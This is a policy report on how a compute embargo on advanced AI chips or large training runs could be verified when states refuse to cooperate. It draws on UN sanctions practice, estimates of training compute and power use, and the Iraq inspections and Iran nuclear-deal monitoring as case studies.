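# Verifying an Embargo on AI Compute When States Do Not Cooperate

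## What a compute embargo is and what checking it requires

A compute embargo is a ban on supplying a state with advanced AI chips, or on that state's use of such chips for computations above a set size. "Compute" means both the capacity of chips to carry out calculations and the amount of calculation they have done. The United Nations has placed many embargoes on weapons and on nuclear and missile goods, but none on compute. The nearest existing measure is the unilateral US ban on advanced AI chips for China. Researchers have also proposed treaties that would cap the size of AI training. Any such ban depends on outsiders being able to tell when someone is breaking it, which is hardest when the target, its suppliers or a major power refuses to help.

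An embargo is a rule that nobody may supply named goods to a named state or group, the target. Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether states are keeping the rule. Enforcement is whatever states do afterwards, from seizing a cargo to using force. Proof of a breach often leads to no penalty. In *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny*, Vorrath (2024) counts only two states, Eritrea and Liberia, that the UN has sanctioned for persistently violating an embargo on another target.

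The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification more loosely, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. That definition suits a developer who wants to prove good conduct without revealing secrets better than it suits a hostile state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares checking AI rules to nuclear arms control, where information about the other side may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured.

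### How a binding UN embargo works

The legal basis is the UN Charter. Under Article 39 the Security Council determines that a situation threatens the peace, and under Article 41 it may then order measures short of armed force, including a complete or partial break in economic relations. UN members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 103 puts that duty above their other international agreements, so a supplier cannot use a trade treaty with the target to justify ignoring the embargo. Such a decision needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). An abstention is not a veto. In July 2023, as Vorrath records, the Council extended its arms embargo on the Central African Republic with China and Russia abstaining.

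That embargo is a fairly typical example of how the Council oversees embargoes. In resolution 2127 of December 2013, the Council set up a committee to oversee the embargo and a panel of experts to assist it, according to the United Nations. All fifteen Council members sit on a sanctions committee and decide by consensus, so even a member elected for two years can hold up a decision. According to the Small Arms Survey, the committee's tasks include monitoring whether states comply, identifying violations and recommending follow-up action to the Council.

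A panel of experts is a small group of specialists who investigate breaches and report them. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, traces the spread of such panels to the 1990s, when committees in New York struggled to follow events on the ground. In June 2024 nine expert bodies served ten of the fourteen sanctions committees. Their members write to governments and companies, travel to the region, interview suspected violators and search databases and social media. They have no police powers and cannot compel anyone to produce documents. In 2016 the panel on North Korea reported that UN members had left about 40% of its requests unanswered. But a panel can publicize its findings. After experts accused Rwanda in 2012 of violating an arms embargo, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and others suspended aid to it.

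States are responsible for everything else. Each must stop its own firms and citizens from supplying the target, and the Council usually asks each to report on how it does so. Vorrath found that only a minority do, at irregular intervals and to no common standard. The embargoes aimed at armed conflicts also lack a standard list of forbidden goods; the usual wording is "arms and related material". The Council did adopt lists for Iran and North Korea, based on those of existing export-control groups. A compute embargo would also need a list, because AI chips are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses, and somebody would have to decide which chips are advanced enough to ban.

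Under export controls, by contrast, a government forbids firms within its reach to sell listed goods to certain buyers without a licence, and the Charter does not oblige other states to join in. Vorrath draws this contrast between the EU's ban on arms exports to Russia and UN embargoes, which have practically global reach. The same government also looks for diversion, the movement of goods from their approved buyer or place to a forbidden one. One of its tools is the end-use check, a visit or inquiry after delivery to confirm that the goods are where the buyer promised and are being used as promised. No outside body verifies the result, but a Security Council veto cannot end the checks.

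### Four kinds of non-cooperation

The target of an embargo may refuse on-site inspections, in which outsiders visit places where banned goods or activity might be. Such inspections are hardly possible without the target's consent unless someone is ready to use force. Kapoor notes that a number of states have refused to work with panels of experts on the ground that the panels were meddling in their internal affairs. Outsiders then depend on informants, evidence found outside the country, and national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other intelligence. A state can use these without anyone's permission, but few states have much of this capability, and those that do seldom share all their intelligence with the rest.

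A supplier state may break the ban or let its firms break it. Vorrath distinguishes governments that ignore an embargo for political or economic reasons from those that lack an effective system for controlling exports and transit. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. In the Central African Republic, Russia notified the sanctions committee of the military trainers it sent from 2018 onwards, while fighters and weapons of the Russian mercenary group Wagner also entered the country. When a supplier is unwilling to cooperate, verifiers lose access to the licences, invoices and customs records it holds.

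Goods on their way to the target may cross a transit state or travel on a ship registered in a third country, the flag state. Either state may refuse an inspection. The Council frequently authorizes UN members to search suspicious cargo on their own territory, and it has also authorized them to inspect suspicious ships off the coasts of Somalia and Libya. But authorization does not require them to search, and a government that would rather not find anything can choose not to. Seizures are among a panel's main sources of physical evidence, so the panel has less to work with when states do not search.

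Finally, a permanent member of the Council can block or abolish the verifying body. Panels normally need a new mandate every year, and Kapoor points out that any permanent member can veto it. In 2023 Russia, whose military was reportedly active in Mali, proposed dissolving the Mali panel. When the Council rejected the proposal, Russia vetoed the renewal of the whole sanctions regime. Council members have also delayed reports that accused them or their partners, and have objected to the appointment of particular experts, which they can do without giving a reason. If an embargo has no end date and the panel's mandate lapses, the ban stays in force with nobody appointed to check it.

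This last kind of refusal is a serious problem for a compute embargo because two permanent members of the UN Security Council, the United States and China, are also the leading AI powers. Either could use its veto to shield itself or an ally, so a UN compute embargo against one of them could not pass.

### Missed breaches, false alarms and late findings

A missed breach is a violation that continues while the verifiers report nothing. How strongly a clean report suggests compliance depends on how likely the verifiers were to find a breach if there was one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding a banned data center. If a search had a 90% chance of finding such a site and found nothing, the probability that the site exists falls to about 9%. If the search had only a 30% chance, the probability falls only to about 41%. When states refuse access, verifiers are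 less likely to find a hidden site, so a clean report is weaker evidence. Vorrath similarly notes that UN panels see only part of the picture because they depend on seizures, captured weapons, satellite images, documents and whatever states and local sources pass on, which can bias their findings.

False alarms are accusations against a state or firm that has kept the rule. They become common when a lot of lawful activity looks like the banned kind. If a country has 200 large data centers, one of them doing banned work, and a remote check wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones, the verifiers will have about ten false alarms and at most one true one. The UN's record of resolving false alarms is uneven. According to Kapoor, its panels set their own standards of evidence, which are closer to a balance of probabilities than to proof beyond reasonable doubt. UN lawyers reportedly advise panels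 to have two independent sources for an allegation, though it is unclear how consistently panels follow this advice. A panel may name a company during an investigation, drop the case for lack of evidence, and never clear the company in a later report.

For a ban on AI training, detection is useful while the computation is still running. Soldiers can still confiscate a smuggled rifle a year after it crossed the border, but taking away chips after a model is trained does not undo the training, because the model is a set of files that its owner can copy and store elsewhere.

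### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, which came to market in 2022, is the usual yardstick. Newer chips do more work, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with twice the computing capacity of an H100 as two. Developers install the chips in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between chips. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and inference is the later use of the finished model. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP.

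The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that compute is the easiest part of AI development to check. Frontier developers need it, it is housed in large physical sites, and it can be counted and withheld, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC making roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The board is more cautious about verification between geopolitical rivals, where hardware would have to detect and respond to tampering and states would have to secure the supply chain against smuggling. A developer could also rent data-center capacity in another jurisdiction without any chips entering the target state.

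A ban on owning chips and a ban on large training runs require different evidence. If owning chips is banned, a single forbidden chip in the country is a breach, and verifiers can check shipments, sales records and stocks. Under a ban on large runs, the state may lawfully own thousands of chips, so verifiers have to establish what those chips computed over a given period. The same chips can serve hospitals, banks or an army, and can run models that are already trained. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a large stock of chips is weak evidence of a large run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates who owns chips from who uses them, and divides the largest developers' use into research, training and inference. To check a ban on large runs, verifiers would need a similar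 breakdown for a state that is unwilling to provide it.

Outsiders can rarely tell exactly how much compute a training run used, even when nobody is deliberately hiding it. Epoch AI estimates that the US company Anthropic used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Claude Opus 4, but marks the figure as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A legal limit of 10^26 would fall inside that range, so the estimate could not show whether the training run exceeded it.

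The drafters of a limit would also have to decide what counts towards it. Epoch AI counts only the final run as "training compute", not the experiments that precede it. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than its older GPT-4.5, although the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher. A fixed limit would also cover more models over time. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If the trend at the time of the estimate continued, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

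### One run in chips, days and megawatts

A worked example gives a sense of scale. In 2025 Epoch AI put the training of Grok 4, Grok-3's successor, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run then known. The length of a run follows from its size, the number of chips and the speed of each:

seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them do 4 × 10^19 a second and need 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, to do 5 × 10^26 operations. That rate is about 40% of the chip's rated peak in the number format common in training; chips lose most of the rest waiting for data and for each other. At 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws roughly 140 MW.

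| H100-equivalents | Power at 1.4 kW each | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 MW | 14 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 145 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 4 years | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 40 years | 8 years |

These assumptions are round numbers, and the result depends on them. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is 103 days instead of 145, because the estimate implies that each chip performs about 5.6 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For power, Epoch multiplies the H100's maximum of 700 W by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, which gives about 1.7 kW per chip at peak. Average draw is about three quarters of that, or 1.3 kW, so a site of 100,000 chips would draw about 130 MW on average and 170 MW at peak. The Grok 4 estimate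 relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch warns are often vague.

The same run would take about four years on 10,000 chips. Few developers would start it, because Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models is growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, frontier models would use some 600 times as much compute by the time the run finished. But if the limit were 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 chips could exceed it in under ten months, using a tenth of the power. A lower limit therefore requires verifiers to be able to find smaller sites.

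It also determines how long verifiers have to detect a run. A UN panel that has a one-year mandate and reports once or twice in that time could easily learn of a run of 103 or 145 days only after it had ended. A million H100-equivalents would finish in two weeks, so verifiers would have to find the site and know its purpose before the run began.

### Four questions for every case

Weapons, centrifuges and chips differ in most respects, but the same four questions apply to any attempt to check a ban on them.

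- What had to be counted? Missiles, shiploads, chips and training runs leave different traces. Some counts also need continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the controlled items are, without which an old total is no longer reliable.
- Who had access? Inspectors may be able to enter declared sites, the ones a state has reported to them, and have no way into undeclared ones. Some verifiers never enter the country.
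- Who refused to cooperate? It may have been the target, a supplier, a transit or flag state, a permanent member of the Security Council, or several of them together.
- What later turned out to be true? Later inspections, seized cargoes and court records sometimes show whether the verifiers were right at the time, and whether they were right early enough for anyone to act on it.

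## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspections forced on an unwilling state

Iraq had lost the Gulf War in 1991 and wanted sanctions lifted, so it had to admit UN inspectors, who had wider powers than any the UN had appointed before. The government then spent four years hiding a biological weapons programme from them. The inspectors eventually exposed the programme, largely by tracing what Iraq had bought abroad.

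### The powers of the inspectors

The Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km, and anything that could serve a nuclear weapons programme. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect the nuclear ones. UNSCOM could also designate undeclared sites for inspection. Other states could not buy Iraqi exports, mainly oil, until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

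In May 1991 the UN and Iraq exchanged letters that gave inspectors the right to go anywhere without notice, copy records, interview staff, take samples out of the country and photograph sites from the air, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The IAEA made its first inspection that month, and UNSCOM, which UNMOVIC replaced in 1999, followed in June.

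To make sure that Iraq did not rebuild its weapons after inspectors destroyed them, the Council approved a plan for long-term monitoring in October 1991, which Iraq accepted only in late 1993. Inspectors then recorded the dual-use equipment at each site as a baseline, so that later teams could tell what had arrived, left or been put to a different use. They tagged equipment and installed cameras and other sensors, and teams based in Baghdad made repeat visits. By 1998 the Baghdad centre had up to 100 staff. These measures gave inspectors continuity of knowledge, but only at sites they already knew about. A US government paper from before the 2003 war, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, acknowledges that Iraq generally accommodated the monitors at declared sites, though it sometimes obstructed them and tampered with the cameras.

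### How the biological programme came to light

Iraq's first declarations, in April and May 1991, listed nothing biological. In August it admitted to some laboratory research but denied ever producing agents in bulk. UNSCOM visited Al-Hakam, Iraq's main site for making biological weapons, that year. According to UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003), Iraq had removed the obvious signs of weapons work and was using the same equipment to make, or try to make, yeast for animal feed. The inspectors noted that several civilian plants had dual-use equipment and found no conclusive evidence against them. Even with full access to the building at Al-Hakam, they could not establish what its equipment had been used for, and the plant kept operating, and even expanded, until 1995.

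Inspectors got their most important evidence from outside Iraq. They used the original packaging of materials found in the country to trace a foreign supplier, who told them which types of bacterial growth medium Iraq had bought and how much. Hospitals need small amounts of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, to diagnose infections, but Iraq had bought quantities suited to weapons production. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) explains that such traces were hard to erase because each purchase had left records with ministries, banks, shippers and customs offices, many of them abroad. Iraq knew that the inspectors were talking to its suppliers but did not know what they had learned, and in many cases it volunteered the names of suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

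In July 1995, under pressure from UNSCOM to explain evidence that included import records, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk, but said nothing about putting them into weapons. In August, Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's military industries, defected. Iraq then handed over documents and acknowledged that it had filled missile warheads and aerial bombs with biological agents. The defection thus widened a disclosure that the import records had already forced. In 1996 Iraq destroyed its Al-Hakam plant under UNSCOM's supervision, along with some 28 tons of growth medium and related ingredients.

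Iraq also understated its work on the nerve agent VX. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), Iraq declared only laboratory research in 1991, UNSCOM found evidence of much more, and Iraq admitted in 1996 to having produced 3.9 tons.

In 1991 and 1992 UNSCOM searched undeclared sites that outside sources had linked to biological weapons, some of them supposedly underground. UNMOVIC reports that UNSCOM found no such facilities. The inspectors were much better at reconstructing past programmes than at finding hidden weapons. Hans Blix, then UNMOVIC's chairman, pointed out in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) that nearly all the weapons UNSCOM saw destroyed were ones that Iraq had declared, most of them in the first years.

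### Comparing the reports of buyer and seller

Suppliers' records had exposed Iraq's past purchases, and the Security Council now wanted the same information about future ones before the goods arrived. Trade was about to grow, because the Council had also decided to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine. In March 1996 the Council unanimously adopted a new monitoring system in resolution 1051, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, later noted that exporting states had until then been free to judge for themselves what was suitable for Iraq.

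The rules are in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (1995). An ordinary purchase of a listed dual-use item went as follows:

1. Iraq notified the monitoring centre in Baghdad of the planned purchase. A joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA in New York gave the transaction a number, which Iraq passed on to the supplier.
2. Before shipment, the supplier's government sent the joint unit its own form, with the item, the supplier, the end user and the expected date.
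3. The unit put the two forms together. Because they carried the same number, it could match them even if buyer and seller described the item differently.
4. Inspectors tagged the item after it arrived and could later check that it was still at the declared site.

For most goods, the system required notices rather than licences. But if inspectors found a listed item that Iraq had not reported, they were to presume that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose, and the item could be destroyed. Inspectors also monitored total quantities. If Iraq imported more of something than its civilian economy could use, the joint unit would tell Iraq to stop, then advise all states to make no new sales.

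Such a comparison exposes a violation only if either the supplier or the buyer reports honestly. If a smuggler and the Iraqi end user both keep quiet, there are no forms to compare. The drafters knew this, so they kept the right to make surprise inspections at the border and anywhere else in Iraq, and they asked transit states to report goods diverted to Iraq on the way. Investigators also compare trade records to find smuggled AI chips, but the buyer's government does not supply its records.

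While inspectors were in Iraq, the system worked fairly well. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq tried to divert any declared import to a banned programme between 1996 and 1998. Inspectors did notice unreported dual-use goods at several sites. Iraq said its facilities had bought them on the "local market", which meant private Iraqi traders with suppliers abroad.

After the inspectors left in December 1998, suppliers' governments kept sending their notices. Iraq stopped sending its own, although its officials kept filling in the forms and handed them all over in 2002. During the same years, Iraq imported at least 380 engines from SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles for a new ballistic missile, using state trading companies and private intermediaries. The Iraq Survey Group describes front companies that Iraq's military industries had set up, many of them as early as 1991, to buy such goods without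 the UN's knowledge. It also found that from about 1998 Iraq's foreign supporters began to include some leading powers, among them members of the Security Council. Russia denied supplying weapons, but the Group had obtained contracts between Iraq and Russian companies.

UNMOVIC concluded that export licences based on the buyer's paperwork had slowed Iraq before 1991 but not stopped it. In its view, reasonable confidence requires controls by all potential suppliers, notices from both supplier and buyer, and inspectors on the ground. Between 1999 and 2002, supplier controls on Iraq were incomplete, only one side gave notices, and there were no inspectors in the country.

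### The collapse of 1998 and the spying affair

By 1996 the main disputes were over access to places that Iraq called sovereign or sensitive, such as presidential palaces and the offices of its security services. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq was moving documents and equipment between these sites. UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for inspecting them. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* criticizes these procedures for giving Iraq leverage over individual inspections, because the two sides then had to negotiate at the gate. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated a memorandum on eight presidential sites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, the Security Council endorsed it and threatened the "severest consequences" for any violation.

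The agreement lasted a few months. In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections, and at the end of October it halted the monitoring too. It backed down in November under the threat of air strikes. In mid-December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, and he withdrew his staff. The United States and the United Kingdom then bombed Iraq for four days, and UNSCOM never returned.

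In January 1999 US newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on Iraq, and US officials confirmed that spies had worked on the inspection teams. Iraq had made this accusation for years. UNSCOM listened to Iraqi security communications to learn what Iraq was moving ahead of inspections. But the units it listened to also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States, which was bombing Iraq, could use the recordings for purposes the Security Council had never approved.

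UNSCOM had no technical service of its own and relied on governments for aircraft, laboratories and experts, which left its independence open to question. In 1998, over 40 of its roughly 60 headquarters staff were on loan from governments, and UNMOVIC, its successor, admits that it was sometimes hard to show that these people answered only to the commission. Several Council members now had a good argument against sending UNSCOM back, and the Council replaced it in December 1999.

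The new body, UNMOVIC, tried to keep receiving intelligence from governments without being suspected of spying for them. Only the chairman and one office received this information, and UNMOVIC was not to pass any back. Inspectors became UN employees. UNMOVIC bought most of its own equipment and commercial satellite images, though it still needed governments to fly its surveillance planes. These changes made it harder for a government to use the inspectors as cover for spying. They also gave governments less reason to help, and the national technical means of a few states were still the best source of leads to undeclared sites.

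### Sixteen weeks under UNMOVIC

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It agreed to inspections in the autumn of 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade and the Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access in resolution 1441. Inspections resumed on 27 November. By the end of February, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), there had been more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, and 84 inspectors were in the country. All the inspections were without notice, access was almost always prompt, and the inspectors never saw convincing evidence that Iraq had known where they were going. They repeated the baseline work at every site that UNSCOM had visited before 1998, checking old tags and the use of each building, because four years without access had left a gap in the record.

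By its final count, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections at 148 sites. UNMOVIC also asked for 54 private interviews with Iraqi scientists but got only 14. At first, nobody would talk without an Iraqi official in the room, and Blix doubted that anyone living under that regime could speak freely even in private.

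The main breach inspectors established was the Al-Samoud 2 missile. Iraq itself had declared flight tests beyond the 150 km limit. In February 2003, a panel of experts from six countries assessed the design for UNMOVIC and concluded that every variant could exceed the limit. Iraq began to destroy the missiles on 1 March. By 17 March it had destroyed 72, according to a joint statement that the IAEA (2003) published. Blix later gave the figure as 50 of the 75 that Iraq had declared as deployed; the figure of 72 may include missiles that had not reached the army. Iraq had declared importing 131 of the SA-2 engines that powered the missile, but inspectors found 231, and UNMOVIC eventually put the imports at 380.

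The aluminium tubes were a harder case because everyone agreed on what Iraq had tried to buy but disagreed about its purpose. The tubes were made of a high-strength alloy that also suits gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Most US intelligence agencies judged that they were for centrifuges, while centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy thought they better fitted an artillery rocket Iraq already made. The IAEA examined the rocket factory, the designs and the purchase records. On 7 March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that it had found no evidence of any use other than rockets. Even knowing the tubes' exact dimensions did not settle what they were for, and a lawful stock of AI chips would pose the same difficulty.

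The UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Group, under Charles Duelfer, published its main report in the autumn of 2004. Unlike earlier inspectors, it had control of the country, captured archives, and officials in custody. It concluded that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. It found a small number of old chemical munitions, but no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it gave up its plans for new ones after the loss of Al-Hakam. The Group agreed with the IAEA about the tubes. It judged that Saddam Hussein hoped to revive the programmes once sanctions ended.

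This largely confirms what the inspectors had reported. Blix had told the Council that, missiles aside, UNMOVIC found no evidence of revived programmes or of significant quantities of banned items. The inspectors' findings on missiles were less complete. UNMOVIC had looked for projects to extend the range of the Al-Samoud 2, for instance by clustering two engines, and found no evidence of them, but it had seen hints of a booster stage that it had no time to investigate. The Iraq Survey Group later found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km. None had reached production, and designs are much easier to hide than factories.

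### Did it work, and could anyone have known?

Evidence from 2004 indicates that Iraq had disarmed, and inspections contributed to this. UNSCOM destroyed the declared weapons and the main biological plant, and UNMOVIC claims that monitoring essentially prevented Iraq from reviving its weapons programmes while inspectors were in the country. It is difficult to say how much inspections contributed, because sanctions limited Iraq's income throughout, and Iraq did not restart production after 1998 either, when nobody was inspecting. Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its weapons itself in the summer of 1991, and it was cleaning up its biological sites just before the first biological inspectors arrived. The prospect of inspection seems to have led Iraq to get rid of the weapons, and to do so in a way that nobody could later confirm.

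The central problem in 2003 was establishing what weapons material Iraq still had. Inspectors used a material balance, in which whatever Iraq had made or imported, minus whatever it had used or destroyed, should equal what was left. Every term was uncertain. UNSCOM (1999) warned that its balances started from totals declared by Iraq, not all of which had been verified, and that some supplier governments had yet to answer its questions. Iraq said, for example, that it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs, built to carry biological agents, at one site. By March 2003 excavations there had accounted for 128, according to the Arms Control Association, and the anthrax in two of them was the strain that Iraq had declared. These findings supported Iraq's account, but 29 bombs were still missing, and digging up casings could not establish how much agent Iraq had once produced.

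Such gaps were weak evidence of hidden weapons, though many people took them as a sign that Iraq had some. A government that had kept the bombs would have had an incomplete account, but so would one that had blown them up without keeping records. If both were equally likely to leave a gap, finding one did not help an analyst decide between them. Blix similarly said that an item might exist, but that its being unaccounted for was no reason to conclude that it did. He also held that, without records or witnesses from Iraq, the world could not be confident that the weapons were gone.

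Inspection can never prove absence, but the visits that found nothing were much better evidence against active weapons programmes than against leftover stocks. In February 1999 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq could still produce significant amounts of weapon-usable nuclear material, but it warned, as the Arms Control Association notes, that it could not be absolutely certain. A nuclear or chemical industry needs plants, staff and a stream of imports, so inspectors who can go anywhere have a good chance of noticing it. They would probably miss a few dozen bombs buried in a desert. Similarly, inspectors would have a better chance of finding a data center with 100,000 chips than a few hundred smuggled chips.

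Iraq would not have granted any of this access without military force or the threat of it. It accepted the terms of 1991 after a military defeat, backed down in November 1998 when air strikes were imminent, and readmitted inspectors in 2002 as an invasion was being prepared. It accepted surveillance flights by American U-2 aircraft only in February 2003. The IAEA's later monitoring in Iran, by contrast, rested on a negotiated agreement. UNMOVIC wrote that inspections and trade controls may need economic, political or military pressure behind them. But an army prepared to invade cannot wait indefinitely, and the invasion ended the inspections when about 25 missiles remained to be destroyed and most of the witnesses to the destruction of 1991 had not been interviewed.

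The threat also needed the Council's backing. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, saw shaky political support as UNSCOM's real weakness and argued that UNMOVIC could succeed only if the Council stood behind it. The Council was united in 1991 and again when it adopted resolution 1441. In between, China, France and Russia increasingly favoured easing the sanctions, and they abstained when the Council created UNMOVIC. This division gave Iraq good reason to hold out. In March 2003 the Council split again, now over whether to give the inspectors more time, and the United States and the United Kingdom went to war without its approval.

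## Iran: an approved channel for dual-use goods, and the loss of access

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, usually called the nuclear deal, Iran accepted monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. For some years the IAEA could keep a running count of Iran's uranium and the centrifuges that enrich it. By late 2026 it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had or where its most highly enriched uranium was.

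### The procurement channel

Under resolution 2231 states could sell Iran nuclear and dual-use goods, but only if the Security Council approved each sale beforehand. This route became known as the procurement channel. A sale went through it in four steps:

1. The supplier's government submitted a proposal to the Security Council.
2. The Procurement Working Group reviewed the proposal. Its members were the states in the deal, including Iran, and an EU representative coordinated the work.
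3. The Joint Commission, which the deal had set up, sent the Council a recommendation.
4. The Council made the decision.

Iran's suppliers had to wait for permission, except for certain nuclear activities that the deal already allowed, which required only a notification. Iran also had a seat on the group that reviewed its purchases. Under the system for Iraq, most sales had required only notices from the buyer and the seller.

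Few governments used the channel. The United Nations (2017) counted 16 proposals in the channel's first year and a half. The Council had approved ten, the proposing states had withdrawn two, and four were pending. A year later, the working group reported on 13 proposals, all from three states, and recommended eight for approval (United Nations, 2018). The Joint Commission later reported that the group had recommended refusing at least one proposal.

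The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, which probably deterred many suppliers. The United Nations (2022) recorded eight notifications in the second half of 2022 but no newly approved proposals. By May 2025 the working group had met 99 times and had nothing to review, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025).

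An empty channel is hard to interpret. Iran may have needed little, made the goods at home, failed to find willing sellers, or bought what it wanted without telling the Council. No one can tell which from the channel's records, because, as in Iraq, a seller and a buyer who both keep quiet leave no paperwork. Seized cargo can help. In October 2022, UN staff examined cruise missile parts that the United Kingdom had intercepted south of Iran, and found that the design and components matched those of earlier missiles of Iranian origin. But this is evidence about Iran's weapons, and little can be learned from it about what the nuclear programme was buying.

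The channel helped verifiers mainly by making some breaches easier to prove. As with unreported imports in Iraq, inspectors did not have to show what an unapproved item was for. A compute embargo with exceptions for hospitals or universities could work the same way, since any banned chip without an approval would be a breach, whatever its use.

### Following uranium and centrifuge parts

During the deal, the IAEA monitored stages of production well before enrichment. It tracked the production and stocks of uranium ore concentrate, which mills make from ore and a conversion plant turns into a gas. Centrifuges spin this gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency also tracked the production and stocks of complete centrifuges, their rotors, which are tubes that spin at very high speed, and the bellows, or flexible joints, that some centrifuges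 have in their rotors.

Suppose Iran had wanted to build a secret enrichment plant. If it took centrifuges from a monitored workshop, inspectors would find fewer machines at the declared sites than the workshop had made. If it took uranium from a monitored mill, they would notice missing concentrate. To avoid both discrepancies, Iran would have needed four hidden sites: a source of ore, a conversion plant, a centrifuge workshop and the enrichment plant. If outsiders had a 30% chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, they would have a 76% chance of finding at least one. Proposals to count AI chips from the factory onwards rely on the same reasoning.

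Two further arrangements helped the agency look beyond the sites it already knew about. The Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's ordinary inspection agreement, gave it broader access to information and locations. Modified Code 3.1 required Iran to hand over design information as soon as it decided to build a nuclear facility, whereas the older version of the rule did not normally require this until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

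### How the inspectors lost access

Iran stopped applying both arrangements in February 2021, and the IAEA has had no access to the centrifuge workshops since. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment it had accepted under the deal. As a result, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and considers that it will never be able to restore that continuity (IAEA, 2025).

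Inspections of declared nuclear material continued because Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Until June 2025, inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They could still measure the uranium at these facilities, but not determine how many centrifuges Iran was making elsewhere.

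On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several places. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

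In Cairo on 9 September, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared facilities. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Iran announced that it would suspend the arrangement when UN sanctions returned later that month. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board adopted another resolution asking for information on its uranium and centrifuges.

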